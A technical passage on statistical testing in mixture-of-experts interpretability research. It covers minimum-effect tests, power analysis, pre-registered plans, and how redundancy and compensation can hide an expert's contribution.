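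Suppose expert A rescues an average of 0.01 logits more than its weight-matched comparison expert, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. With 10,000 prompts the standard error is 0.005, so the difference is two standard errors from zero and p is just below 0.05. But 0.01 logits changes the odds of the right answer over the foil by only one percent, which is too little to credit A with recalling locations. The experimenter therefore has to decide, before the validation run, how large an advantage would support that claim.

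### Testing against a minimum

In a **minimum-effect test**, the candidate passes only if the whole confidence interval lies above the minimum. In an **equivalence test**, the experimenter sets a negligible range around zero and may call the effect negligible only if the whole interval lies inside that range. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* notes that both are ordinary t-tests against a value other than zero.

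The equivalence test and the minimum-effect test use slightly different intervals. The usual equivalence procedure, described in the primer *Equivalence Tests*, runs two one-sided tests, one against each end of the range, and both must be significant. With a 5 percent error rate for each, this is the same as checking that a 90 percent interval lies within the range. For minimum-effect tests, Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025), in *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, recommend a 95 percent interval if an effect in either direction would be relevant, and allow 90 percent if only one direction would be. Only a positive advantage supports a claim about A, so 90 percent would be enough, but 95 percent is the safer default.

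In the invented example, take 100 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.5 for the paired differences. The standard error is 0.5 / √100 = 0.05, which gives a 95 percent interval of about ±0.10. With a minimum of 0.15 logits, the results are:

| A compared with | Advantage | 95% interval | Above zero? | Above the minimum? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B, the nearest in weight | 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.50 | yes | yes |
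| B, at equal length | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.20 | barely (p = 0.048) | no |

The second result would pass a test against zero, because its lower limit is 0.001 before rounding, but it fails the minimum-effect test. That failure doesn't show that the advantage is negligible, because the 90 percent interval (0.02 to 0.18) extends past the upper end of the negligible range (−0.15 to 0.15). The data show a small positive advantage but don't settle whether it reaches the minimum. If the average stayed at 0.10, about 270 prompts would bring the 90 percent interval inside the negligible range.

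More data can turn an inconclusive result into a clear one. In the textbook chapter's example, two groups of people differ by 0.32 points in mood, and the researchers consider anything under half a point too small to matter. With 15 people per group, they can't rule out either a difference of zero or a difference of half a point. With 200 per group and the same averages, they can rule out both, so the difference is real but too small to matter.

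A wide interval around zero is not evidence that an expert has no effect. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a study of robot control, sensibly requires a result to be reported as "no difference detected", never "equivalent", when its interval crosses zero but extends beyond the negligible range.

### Which scale to use

The same result can pass on one scale and fail on another. The minimums in this table are only illustrations:

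| Scale | Possible minimum | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| logits | 0.15 | depends on how strongly the experimenter corrupts the prompt |
| nats of loss | 0.05 | a few badly affected tokens can produce the average |
| share of the layer's effect | a quarter | means little if the layer itself matters little |
| standardised effect, d | 0.2 | depends on how much the effect varies between prompts |
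| selectivity ratio | worst side effect at most a third of the main effect | a tiny main effect can pass |

Logits are the natural unit for the minimum effect in patching, since the effect is measured in logits. With a minimum of 0.15 logits, the patch must multiply the odds of the right answer over the foil by at least 1.16.

**Nats** are a suitable unit for measuring the effect of ablation on ordinary text. Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight active experts in OLMoE's earlier layers and treated the resulting loss increase of up to 0.083 nats as tolerable. They say that the last layer "breaks" when they remove two experts, which raises the loss by 0.155 nats. Their threshold must lie between these values, but they did not fix it in advance. The gap matters because an increase of 0.083 nats raises perplexity by 9 percent, while 0.155 nats raises it by 17 percent.

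A minimum set as a share of the layer's effect is easy to understand. In the study by Lu and colleagues, the Qwen3 expert L44E069 accounts for 51.4 percent of its layer's rescue, with an interval of 41 to 61 percent. Their Mixtral candidate, L19E006, accounts for about 22 percent, with an interval of 4 to 39 percent. If the minimum were a quarter, the Qwen3 expert would pass and the Mixtral expert would be undecided. But half of the Qwen3 layer's rescue is only 8 percent of the logits that the noise removed.

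**The standardised effect d** (Cohen's d, as in the Engmann audit) lets researchers compare tests with different units, but it mixes the size of an effect with its consistency. Here are three ways for an expert to gain an average of 0.40 logits over 100 prompts:

| Pattern | Average | Standard deviation | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gains on most prompts, varying around 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
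| 4 logits on 10 prompts, none on the rest | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.33 |
| 10 logits on 4 prompts, none on the rest | 0.40 | 1.96 | 0.20 |

If an expert has the same positive effect on a share s of the prompts and none on the others, then

d = √(s / (1 − s))

The formula no longer contains the size of the effect. An expert that adds 10 logits on 4 percent of prompts and one that adds 0.1 logits on 4 percent of prompts both have a d of 0.2. An expert with a small d can therefore have a very large effect on a narrow kind of prompt.

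Real results can also look different when measured in d. The intervals that Lu and colleagues report imply that L44E069's advantage over its weight-matched expert has a d of about 0.59 at the original lengths and 0.49 at equal length. Equalising the lengths cut the advantage in logits by more than half, but it cut d by only 17 percent because shortening the vectors also reduced the variation between prompts. The equal-length result comfortably passes a minimum d of 0.2, but it is undecided against a minimum of 0.15 logits because its interval (0.119 to 0.259) includes that value.

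The textbook chapter and Riesthuis and Cribbie both advise setting the minimum effect in raw units. A minimum set in d also has a flaw, because the experimenter must convert it with a standard deviation estimated from the same data. For most single-expert tests, it is better to set the minimum in logits and report d next to it.

The selectivity ratio needs to be paired with a minimum size for the main effect. An expert with an effect of 0.03 logits on locations and at most 0.01 on anything else would satisfy the one-third rule, but its effect on locations is too small to justify calling it a location expert.

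### What can justify the number

Riesthuis and Cribbie reviewed 42 psychology articles that used minimum-effect tests and found 60 minimums. Researchers gave no justification for 17 of them, took 15 from effect sizes in earlier studies, and set six after their own study. An experimenter who knows the result will be tempted to choose a minimum just below it.

An experimenter can justify a minimum effect with a positive control, by running the same intervention on a component whose role other evidence has established and requiring the candidate expert to reach some fraction of its effect, such as half. Riesthuis and Cribbie warn against borrowing effect sizes from earlier work, because an effect found before need not be the smallest that matters. The warning applies less to a positive control in the same model, which at least shows how large a real contribution can be there. But the control's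 effect is also an estimate. The routing-weight control in the Engmann audit had a d of 0.231 with an interval of 0.09 to 0.37, so half of the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.19.

**The spread among comparison experts** shows how much ordinary experts differ. Suppose B, C and D rescued 0.20, 0.10 and 0.06 logits on the discovery prompts. The largest gap between any two is 0.14, so a minimum effect of 0.15 requires A to beat its match by more than these experts differ. With seven comparison experts, the standard deviation of their effects is a more stable measure of spread than the largest gap. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses measured variation similarly. It treats a difference between two probes (small models that read information from a network's activity) as negligible if it is within ±0.03, which is twice the 0.015 variation it allows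 between the best layers.

The minimum effect can need to be much larger, depending on how the claim will be used. Lu and colleagues kept only facts for which the right answer led the foil by at least 1 logit, so removing an expert that contributes 0.15 logits would not put the foil ahead for any of them. An effect of that size may be enough to claim that an expert contributes to recall, but not that removing it suppresses an answer. An engineer who wants to delete an expert safely needs an equivalence test instead, to check that loss on other text rises by less than the largest acceptable amount.

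### How many prompts

Power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size. For paired differences tested against zero, the approximate number of prompts is

n = ((z₁ + z₂) / d)²

where z₁ is the number of standard errors that the significance cut-off requires and z₂ depends on the power (0.84 for 80 percent). For d = 0.2 the results are:

| Cut-off for p | Where it comes from | z₁ | Prompts |
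| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | one planned test | 1.96 | about 196 |
| 0.0025 | Bonferroni for 20 tests | 3.02 | about 373 |
| 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ | Bonferroni for all 6,144 experts in Qwen3 | 4.46 | about 703 |

Correcting for 6,144 tests requires 3.6 times as many prompts as a single test, while detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many. The sample-size formula assumes independent prompts, so an experimenter whose prompts share relations or templates needs more prompts than it gives.

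It also assumes a test against zero. For a minimum-effect test, what counts is the distance between the expected effect and the minimum:

n = ((z₁ + z₂) · standard deviation / (expected effect − minimum))²

With a standard deviation of 0.5 and a minimum advantage of 0.15, the test needs about 31 prompts if the true advantage is 0.40 and about 784 if it is 0.20. Distinguishing 0.20 from zero would take only 49. If the true advantage equals the minimum, no number of prompts will make the test pass reliably. Researchers often plan for the wrong test. Only 7 of the 30 power analyses in the review by Riesthuis and Cribbie were for a minimum effect.

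The formula is least reliable when a few prompts account for most of the effect. The experimenter can then simulate the test, as *Ready to ROC?* teaches for memory research. Each run draws a few hundred prompts at random, with replacement, from the discovery results and applies the planned test. Repeating this shows how often the test passes. The simulation should assume a smaller effect than the one measured in discovery, because the search tends to overstate the effect of the expert it selects.

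The same formula gives the smallest effect that a test can reliably detect with a given sample size. At p < 0.05 and 80 percent power, this minimum is about 2.8 standard errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports it for each of its null results. The Engmann audit used 200 tokens per cell, so its standard error for d was about 1 / √200 = 0.07, which gives the half-width of 0.14 that Engmann and colleagues report. At p < 0.05, the minimum detectable d per cell was therefore about 0.20. At the audit's corrected threshold of 0.0025, the minimum rises to 0.27, and a true d of 0.20 would be significant only about 40 percent of the time.

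A cell of this size is also too small to show that an effect is negligible, unless the range counted as negligible is wide. Even if the estimate were zero, the 90 percent interval for d would run from −0.12 to 0.12. Showing that d lies within ±0.10 would take about 860 tokens, for 80 percent power when the true effect is zero.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* also warns about reporting the smallest range that happens to contain the interval. This range shows which effects the data exclude, but it doesn't establish equivalence, because nobody decided beforehand that effects inside it were too small to matter.

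Readers can use the same arithmetic to check other people's claims. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audits claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. It calls a claim "underpowered for its own assertion" if the reported sample is smaller than the claim's own margin requires. Such a claim may still be true, but the sample is too small to support it.

### Writing the plan

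The plan has to settle everything that could otherwise depend on the validation results. For expert A it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Candidate | expert A, with its layer and the last position of the prompt |
| Intervention | add A's patch vector with routing fixed |
| Outcome | right-answer logit minus foil logit, averaged over prompts |
| Comparison expert | the co-active expert nearest in routing weight in the clean run |
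| Matching tolerance | weight within 20 percent of A's |
| Exclusions | clean lead below 1 logit, corruption drop below 0.5, or no acceptable match |
| Sample | 100 prompts after exclusions, analysed once |
| Minimum effect | 0.15 logits, from the spread of B, C and D on the discovery prompts |
| Correction | none for the one primary test; Holm for any further claims |

The last entry is a table of verdicts, so that nobody has to interpret an awkward combination after seeing it. The weight-matched comparison comes first because the claim depends on it:

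| Weight-matched advantage | Equal-length advantage | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| above 0.15 | above 0.15 | A has the larger effect, and its direction is more useful than B's |
| above 0.15 | interval includes 0.15 | A has the larger effect; the reason is undecided |
| above 0.15 | within ±0.15 | A has the larger effect, mainly because its patch vector is longer |
| interval includes 0.15 | any | the size of A's advantage is undecided |
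| below 0.15 | any | the claim fails |

The worked example belongs in the second row. A minimum of 0.15 is harder to reach at equal length, where A's patch vector has half its normal length, so the plan could set a lower minimum there. Riesthuis and Cribbie recommend a separate minimum for each hypothesis, because researchers often apply one minimum to many tests without asking whether it suits them all.

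Pilot data can inform a plan if they are excluded from the final test. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) tested whether further training changed a model's accuracy on three tasks by less than 5 percentage points. The plan was written after pilot runs with two random seeds and before the runs with six others. It specified one conclusion if the change was within this margin on all three tasks and another if it was not.

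### A study with pass marks fixed in advance

Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) give a detailed example of this practice in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*. They studied a common error in long calculations, in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but does the rest correctly. In five models without experts, they looked for the layers that write the sign, then tried to change the sign by subtracting a "minus" direction from the hidden state at those layers.

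The researchers used 1,000 cases for discovery and kept 2,253 for the held-out tests. Before computing any held-out result for a model, they committed the plan for that model to git. Each commit contained the layers to test, six predictions with their pass marks, and the held-out cases. For Mistral-Small, for example, one pass mark was a change in at least 20 percent of the wrong signs in determinant problems, and 57.5 percent (46 of 80) changed.

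For Phi-4 they predicted failure, with at most 10 percent of signs changing. In the test, 6 of 145 signs changed (4.1 percent), with an interval of roughly 2 to 9 percent. Because the whole interval is below 10 percent, this is good evidence that the effect is small, not just a failure to detect a large one.

Agarwal and colleagues report that, of the 29 predictions with a pass mark, 23 succeeded, five were near-misses and one was a miss. They withdrew a thirtieth pass mark on the day they committed the plan, before taking any measurements. One of the 23 successes was an exploratory test that they added later, so the stricter count is 22 of 28.

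Four of the near-misses came from Gemma. The plan specified layers 55 and 58, but the held-out data suggested that 58 and 60 were better. Agarwal and colleagues write that they scored Gemma at the planned layers anyway, as a fixed plan requires. But the paper is inconsistent, because its main text describes layers 58 and 60 as the ones fixed on discovery data. The 18 changed signs in Gemma's one success also match the count for a run at layers 58 and 60.

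The "near-miss" label is too lenient in at least one case. At layers 58 and 60 in Gemma, the plus and minus cases fell in the opposite order to the prediction, and this counts as a near-miss although a similar reversal in Qwen counts as a miss. Treating all six as failures is simpler.

Most of the pass marks also ignore the uncertainty in the estimate. One prediction required Qwen's preference for the written sign to peak late in the network in at least 60 percent of cases, and it passed with 61.2 percent (90 of 147). The 95 percent interval runs from about 53 to 69 percent, so a minimum-effect test would have left this prediction undecided. Other pass marks required only that an effect be in the predicted direction.

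A minimum effect set in logits may not be enough to support a claim about what a model writes. At the same steering strength, the intervention reduced the written sign's lead by an average of 8.0 logits in Phi-4 and 7.2 in Llama, but it changed 4.1 percent of the signs in Phi-4 and 43.6 percent in Llama. Phi-4's wrong signs had a median lead of 17.8 logits, so a reduction of 8 usually left them ahead.

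### The objection that thresholds are arbitrary

No property of a model makes 0.15 logits the right minimum. A fixed threshold can also lead to opposite verdicts when the difference is trivial. In Command A+, for example, the Spanish experts passed Salomone and colleagues' one-third rule by 0.002 nats, and the code experts failed it by 0.009. Engmann and colleagues prefer to read their results as estimates and put little weight on individual accept-or-reject decisions.

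*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, a primer on equivalence testing, accepts that researchers will choose different minimum effects, but argues that this is not a flaw because readers can scrutinise a stated minimum. If experimenters report estimates without a minimum, they can decide after seeing the data whether to call an effect "small" or "near zero".

Reporting the interval and its distance from the minimum effect mostly solves the problem of narrow verdicts. A result whose interval includes the minimum then counts as undecided, whichever side the estimate is on. The interval's lower limit is also the largest minimum that the result would have passed. For expert A, the lower limit is 0.30 logits in the weight-matched comparison, so a reader who would have required 0.25 instead of 0.15 reaches the same verdict. In the equal-length comparison, it is 0.001 logits, so almost any minimum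 would have left the claim unsupported.

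## When one expert fails the test: groups, redundancy and compensation

A candidate may show no effect, or no more effect than its neighbours, because it has nothing to do with the behaviour. An expert that does contribute can also fail these tests, either because other experts do the same work or because other parts of the model adjust to compensate when it is removed. Distinguishing between these three explanations takes experiments on more than one component.

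### Two experts that each seem useless

Suppose that experts X and Y each add one unit of some signal to the hidden state, and that a later layer turns this signal into a lead for the right answer. One unit is enough for the full lead of 2 logits, and a second unit adds nothing:

| Removed | Signal left | Lead of the right answer (logits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 2 | 2 |
| X | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 1 | 2 |
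| X and Y | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who removes experts one at a time would dismiss both, although removing them together abolishes the behaviour. The interaction captures the difference:

interaction = cost of removing both − cost of removing X − cost of removing Y

Here the interaction is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2. It would be zero if the drops from the two separate removals added up to the drop from removing both. It would be negative if the behaviour needed both signals, because removing either one or both would then cause the same drop of 2 logits (2 − 2 − 2 = −2).

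Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the definition of causation behind ablation, which says that X causes an effect if the effect would not have happened without X. He uses a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at once. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so by this definition neither throw caused it to break. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed.

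Mueller advises adding components as well as removing them. In the example, putting X's contribution into a run that lacks both experts raises the lead from 0 to 2 logits, which shows that X can produce the behaviour. Patching into a corrupted run works similarly, so it can find experts that ablation misses. For the same reason, the rescue of 0.463 logits for L44E069, the Qwen3 candidate, doesn't measure how much the intact model would lose without that expert.

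Overdetermination is easier to suspect than to confirm. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He expects the effects of several causes to add up in most cases, with each contributing a measurable share. A test with too few prompts can still miss an expert whose share is small. Evidence of redundancy therefore needs to show that removing each expert alone has an effect close to zero, with a narrow interval, and that removing them together has a large effect.

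### Telling the explanations apart

The table assumes that X has failed a removal test and that Y is the suspected duplicate or backup:

| | Removing both | Restoring X alone when both are missing | Y's contribution after X is removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X is irrelevant | costs the same as removing Y alone | no rescue | unchanged |
| X and Y do the same work | behaviour lost | rescue | unchanged |
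| Y compensates for X | behaviour lost | rescue | grows |

Removing both experts separates irrelevance from the other two explanations, but it cannot distinguish duplication from compensation. That requires measuring how much Y contributes to the right answer before and after removing X.

Experts in the same layer work in parallel on the same hidden state, so with routing fixed, removing X cannot change what the other active experts compute for that token. Any compensation must then come from later layers, which narrows the search for Y. Masking X also allows compensation within the layer, because the router selects a replacement and raises the other weights. If removing X hurts under fixed routing but not under masking, the replacement or the reweighting has probably made up for the loss.

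To detect compensation by later layers, the experimenter can compare the total effect of removing X with its direct effect, which is the change in the logits when all later components keep the outputs they had with X in place. If the direct effect were a drop of 2 logits and the total effect a drop of 0.5, the later layers would have offset 1.5.

Some of that offset may come from a component that already opposes X in the intact model, rather than from repair. Suppose X adds 2 logits and a later component always subtracts half of what X adds, leaving a net contribution of 1 logit. Removing X also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 1 instead of 2, even though no backup has become more active. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent self-repair is a counterweight of this kind. When X is removed, a counterweight's contribution moves from negative towards zero,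 whereas a backup's contribution starts small and grows.

Both mechanisms can operate together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studied Pythia-410M, a model with no experts, and removed ten of its retrieval heads one after another. Retrieval heads are attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. As more of them were removed, backup heads contributed more, and the heads that normally suppress copying did so less. By the tenth removal, the suppression had almost disappeared.

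*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) offers a practical way to search for backups. It removes a known set of components, then ranks the others by how much their own ablation effects grow:

growth of Y = cost of removing Y once X is gone − cost of removing Y alone

This is the same quantity as the interaction defined above. On a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name, the method found the backup heads that earlier work had documented. It has so far been used to rank attention heads, but the calculation would be the same for experts.

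Removing one candidate first and then each of the other active experts also takes far fewer runs than testing every pair. Qwen3 activates 8 experts in each of 48 layers, or 384 per token, so testing every pair would take 73,536 runs per prompt. Fixing one candidate reduces this to 383, plus the single removals for comparison. The strongest backup found this way has still been selected from many experts, so it needs to be tested on fresh prompts.

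### The routed pair in Mixtral

A test of a group of experts also needs controls, starting with other groups of the same size. Lu and colleagues ran such a test in Mixtral, where their single candidate had shown no advantage over its partner. For each prompt, they patched in the two experts that the router had selected in the clean run.

This pair rescued 0.461 logits, almost exactly the 0.457 that the whole layer rescued, but the match is not evidence that the pair is special. If the router selects the same two experts in the clean and the corrupted run, adding both patch vectors turns the corrupted output into the clean output, whatever the experts compute. The router selected the same two in 58 of the 128 cases. In the other 70, the corrupted run used one or two experts that the clean run did not, and patching the pair left their contributions in place. Lu and colleagues rightly call the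 result a reconstruction check.

They then compared the pair with other pairs:

| Comparison | Cases | Lead of the routed pair (logits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| average of eight random pairs from the layer | 128 | 0.303 (0.217 to 0.385) |
| average of all other pairs within the routing union | 70 | 0.176 (0.068 to 0.281), p = 0.0048 |

The routing union contains every expert that was active in the clean or the corrupted run.

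A pair can easily outperform the average of the other pairs in the first comparison. A layer with eight experts has 27 other pairs. When the same two experts are active in both runs, 15 of those pairs contain no active expert, so patching them changes nothing, and the other 12 contain only one. If the experts' effects simply add up, rescues of 0.461 for the pair and 0.490 for the whole union imply an average lead of about 0.35. The measured lead of 0.303 can therefore be explained without any special relationship between the two experts.

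The second comparison is fairer, because every expert in it was active in at least one run. But a pair can win it without any interaction. Suppose the router selects P and Q in the clean run and that R is active only in the corrupted run. Patched alone, they rescue 0.40, 0.00 and 0.05 logits, and these effects add:

| Pair | Rescue |
| --- | --- |
| P and Q (routed) | 0.40 |
| P and R | 0.45 |
| Q and R | 0.05 |

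The routed pair beats the average alternative (0.25) by 0.15 logits, although Q contributes nothing and the pair of P and R rescues more. Beating the average therefore does not show that the routed pair is the best one, or even that both its members contribute.

Showing that two experts interact requires comparing the pair's rescue with the sum of their separate rescues. Lu and colleagues do not report this comparison or claim an interaction. Reconstructed from their averages, the sum is roughly 0.50, assuming their candidate rescues nothing when it is inactive in the clean run. This is close to the pair's 0.461, so there is no sign that the two experts achieve more together than separately.

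The pair also changes from prompt to prompt, because the router chooses it each time. The result therefore supports the claim that the experts the router selects in the clean run are on average more useful than the alternatives, but it doesn't identify two particular experts that handle factual recall. Letting the router define the group means there is no search to correct for. An experimenter who searches for the best pair among eight active experts has to correct for comparing 28 pairs.

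### Removing experts one after another

In OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues removed between one and seven of the eight active experts in a layer, starting with the highest routing weight. They did this at 500 token positions for each layer and number of experts. The table gives the average rise in loss, in nats, for four of the six layers, numbered from 0:

| Experts removed | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
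| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

Among the tested layers from 0 to 9 (layer 15 is the last), the largest loss is 0.083 nats, at layer 9. Engmann and colleagues attribute these small losses to redundancy.

At layer 15 the loss rises fairly steadily as active experts are removed, as it would if each expert did a separate part of the work. If the experts were copies of one another, the loss would barely change at first, then jump once the last copy was gone.

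In the earlier layers, none of the first seven removals causes a jump. The eighth expert might be able to do everything alone, but this is unlikely because it has the lowest weight. Removing it as well would test this. More plausibly, later layers make up for the loss, or the experts' output at that one token matters little for the next word. Measuring the direct effect, or removing experts from several layers at once, would help to separate these two explanations.

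Similar experts are not necessarily redundant either. Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, found that the inputs the router sends to different experts overlap heavily in six models. They then kept the routing fixed in three of the models and added the selected experts back in order of router score. Adding the next expert improved prediction in 24 of 39 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive. In the last layer of OLMoE, the first addition lowered the loss by 0.091 nats and the last by 0.003. Experts with similar inputs can therefore still contribute separately, though lower-ranked experts contribute less.

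### What the tail means for an average

The average of 0.431 nats at layer 15 is unrepresentative of most tokens, since the median is below 0.02 and the 95th percentile is 2.633. Removing seven experts lowers the probability of the right word by less than 2 percent of its value on the typical token, but divides it by at least 14 on the worst 5 percent. These tokens, about 25 in all, account for at least 30 percent of the average.

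The average increase in loss can also be small when some tokens are strongly affected. At layer 9, the average is only 0.083 nats, but the 95th percentile is 0.709, so the probability of the right word falls by at least half for about one token in 20. An expert that matters for a rare kind of prompt could look dispensable in an average over general text.

An experimenter who suspects this should test the expert on prompts that call for the behaviour and report the median and upper percentiles as well as the mean. The badly affected tokens may also suggest a new behaviour to test on fresh prompts.

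### Disabling about 20 experts at once

*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* reports a group removal with a large effect. For each factual question, Bandarkar and colleagues masked the experts that their routing comparison had picked out, on average 20.4 of 5,760 in GLM-4.5-Air and 16.7 of 6,144 in Qwen3. They then counted how many previously right answers became wrong:

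| Experts disabled | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| those chosen for this question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| those chosen for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| a random set of the same size | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The paper's headline figure of over 40 percent comes from pooling both models, which gives about 43 percent. Qwen3 alone does not exceed 40 percent.

Bandarkar and colleagues matched the random sets on size and range of layers but don't mention matching them on how often the experts are used, so the 5.0 and 4.4 percent figures probably understate the damage from removing equally active experts.

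GLM kept about half of its right answers when the chosen experts were disabled, and it failed in every language on only 18 percent of its questions. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that the model reached the surviving answers by other pathways. They note as evidence that disabling these experts also turned 3.9 percent of GLM's wrong answers right, more than the roughly 2 percent that change between ordinary runs. But disabling random sets of experts also corrected 3.9 percent, so this result shows that disturbing the routing can change an answer but doesn't show that these particular experts have backups.

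They also found that removal worked less well on questions the model had answered correctly in more than 80 percent of languages. Well-known facts may have more backups, but the model also gave few wrong answers to those questions for the statistical comparison to use, so the method may have chosen experts less accurately. Masking lets the router choose replacements, so repeating the removal with routing fixed would show how much those replacements and the changed weights contribute.

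### Producing an effect and being needed for it

Athmaram and colleagues removed one religion expert that Qwen3 had selected by itself and found no reliable selective drop in religious words (−0.09 percentage points against a norm-matched control on 42 prompts, interval −0.43 to 0.24). The probability of the expected answer fell about 4 percent more, in relative terms, than with the control (interval from a 10 percent fall to a 2 percent rise), so a modest drop remains possible.

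Yet forcing religion experts into the selected set made religious words several times more likely. The two findings are compatible because an expert can produce an effect without being necessary for it. In the example with X and Y, either expert can produce the full lead, so neither one in particular is necessary.

Redundancy isn't the only possible explanation for the difference, because the two experiments also differed in scale. Athmaram and colleagues forced one expert in each of 16 layers, often at more than its natural weight, but removed only one expert at a single layer. In one of their comparisons, steering the whole band of layers raised the probability of concept words by a factor of 17 to 28, while steering only the few experts that the Chinese and English words share raised it by a factor of 2 to 4. If the effect builds up over many layers, removing one expert should have little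 effect even if no other expert compensates. They suggest testing whole paths next. The proper counterpart to the forcing experiment would be to remove all 16 religion experts on prompts where the router selects them, and compare the result with removing 16 equally active experts.

Bandarkar and colleagues found the reverse pattern. Disabling their chosen experts often stopped the model from answering correctly, but raising the same experts' router scores, which they tried only briefly, did not help it answer in languages where it had failed. They suggest that the experts need information from earlier layers, which is missing when the model fails. A group of experts can therefore be necessary for many answers without being sufficient to produce them.
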